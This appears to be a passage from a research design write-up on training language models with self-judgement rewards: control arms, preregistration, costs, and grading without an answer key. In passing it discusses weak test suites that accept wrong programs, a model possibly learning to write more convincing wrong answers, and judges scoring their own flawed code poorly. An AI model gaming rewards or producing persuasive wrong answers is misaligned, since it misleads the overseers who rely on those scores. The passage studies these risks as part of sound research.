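| Self-judgement, the vote and the shuffled reward tie, and all beat the frozen model | Elicitation that doesn't depend on which answers earn the reward, such as format repair |
| The judge ranks answers well, but self-judgement ties with the shuffled reward while ground truth beats both | The model can check answers, but its checking didn't improve training |
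| The judge ranks answers well, but no reward arm beats the frozen model, while distillation does | The model can learn the task, but this reward training is too weak to test a judge |
| Self-judgement beats both controls, but the judge's ranking falls to chance among answers of similar length and format | The judge probably rewards a useful style of answer |

When a good judge produces no extra gain, the ground-truth arm is needed to find out why. If ground-truth rewards improve the model, the problem is probably the pattern of the judge's mistakes, such as rejecting long correct answers on every puzzle. If ground-truth rewards don't improve the model either, the experiment needs more updates or easier training puzzles.

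Self-judgement might also win on wrong-favourite puzzles and lose on right-favourite ones. The verdicts would then contain real information, but the training could still leave the model worse overall. If self-judgement has an advantage only in the family with the stronger starting point, that would suggest a model has to be fairly good at a task before its verdicts are useful. With only two families, though, other differences between them could also explain the result.

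### Registering the plan

A design with six arms, three groups of problems and two families allows dozens of comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance. Researchers should publish the primary outcome, the group definitions, the number of seeds and the table of readings before the main runs. They should also commit to keeping collapsed runs in the analysis, because excluding them could favour whichever arm collapses more often.

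Zhang's July 2026 study is a useful example because it includes the failures of its own plan. It tested whether training suffers when a coding test suite accepts wrong programs. The plan set five seeds, 400 steps and a 1.5-point margin for acceptable loss in advance. The model trained with stricter tests finished 0.20 points ahead on held-out tasks, and the upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points, well inside the margin.

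The plan also required a check of the labels before training could start. Zhang inspected 24 programs that the weak tests had accepted and the stricter ones had rejected. Eight of the verdicts depended on properties of the tests, not mistakes by the scoring program, so the check was void. A replacement check failed when evidence overturned six of 20 labels. The plan's figures implied that it had only about a 1% chance of passing. Zhang then added a rule that any such check must have at least an 80% chance of passing if the instrument works.

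The self-judgement experiment could use a check of this kind to avoid training runs that have no hope of working. The untrained judge would be scored on how often it prefers right answers to the favourite wrong one on 200 separate wrong-favourite puzzles. To pass, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its average score would have to be above 50%. A judge that followed popularity would score below 50%. If scores vary between puzzles with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, a judge with a true average of 57% would pass about 88% of the time.

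Zhang also wrote three possible conclusions in advance and used the share of truly wrong programs to choose between them, which makes it harder to find a flattering interpretation later. An unplanned result shows why the groups of tasks to be compared also need to be registered in advance. After seeing the data, Zhang chose to compare the models on 47 held-out tasks with weak tests. The model trained on stricter tests was 1.6 points ahead and led in all five seeds. But allowing for 106 possible ways to define the group gave p-values from 0.09 to 0.39, and the difference had the opposite sign in another model family.

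### Cost

Xu and colleagues spent $3,171 on 48 runs that generated 5.3 billion tokens, or about $0.60 per million. They used a hosted service and trained a small set of weights added to an 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the cost came from sampling rather than updating weights.

At that price, one run of the experiment would cost about $220, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer, 500 per verdict and about 63,000 answers for evaluation. Five trained arms, 13 seeds and two families make 130 runs, which would cost about $29,000 in total. Runs would cost less in arms that need no verdicts, and more with larger models or longer solutions.

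A cheaper first stage would run only self-judgement, the vote and the shuffled reward in one model family, which takes 39 runs and costs about $8,600. If self-judgement beats both controls, the remaining money is best spent on the second family. If it doesn't, the ground-truth and distillation arms should be run first, because they show whether the training could have worked. The registered plan should include this order.

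### When nobody can check the answers

Without an answer key, researchers can still train the self-judgement, vote and shuffled arms, but they can't sort the problems or measure the primary outcome. Agreement between samples can't replace the key, because it also rises when a model repeats the same wrong answer more often.

Experts could supply some of the missing labels. They need to grade each distinct answer only once, so the three most common answers to each of 200 problems would take at most 600 judgements, plus more for any new answers that appear after training. The experts shouldn't know which arm an answer came from. Even so, if they accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a true advantage of 5 points will look like 4. Their mistakes could also favour one arm, because training on self-judgement might teach a model to write more convincing wrong answers.

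Using a stronger model as the judge may not solve this. In an exploratory part of the study, Zhang asked two large models to separate working programs from wrong ones that had passed weak tests. With programs written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the judges gave the working program the higher score 89% and 79% of the time. With their own programs, this fell to 62% and 64%. When the two judges swapped programs, the rates stayed between 59% and 64%, so the large models' programs seem to have been hard to judge even for a model that hadn't written them. Most of the wrong programs had no working program for the same task to compare with, so even these rates may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

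Zhang recommends combining judges, including people, that tend to make different mistakes, and relying where possible on checks that need no judgement. The benefit depends on how different the mistakes are. If two judges each miss 40% of wrong answers independently, both will miss 16% of them. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 28%.

Some questions, such as forecasts, can't be scored until the outcome is known. Researchers can train the models in each arm now, store their answers and score them later. For questions that never get an answer, the best available evidence is a result from similar problems that have an answer key, and researchers have to assume how far that result carries over.
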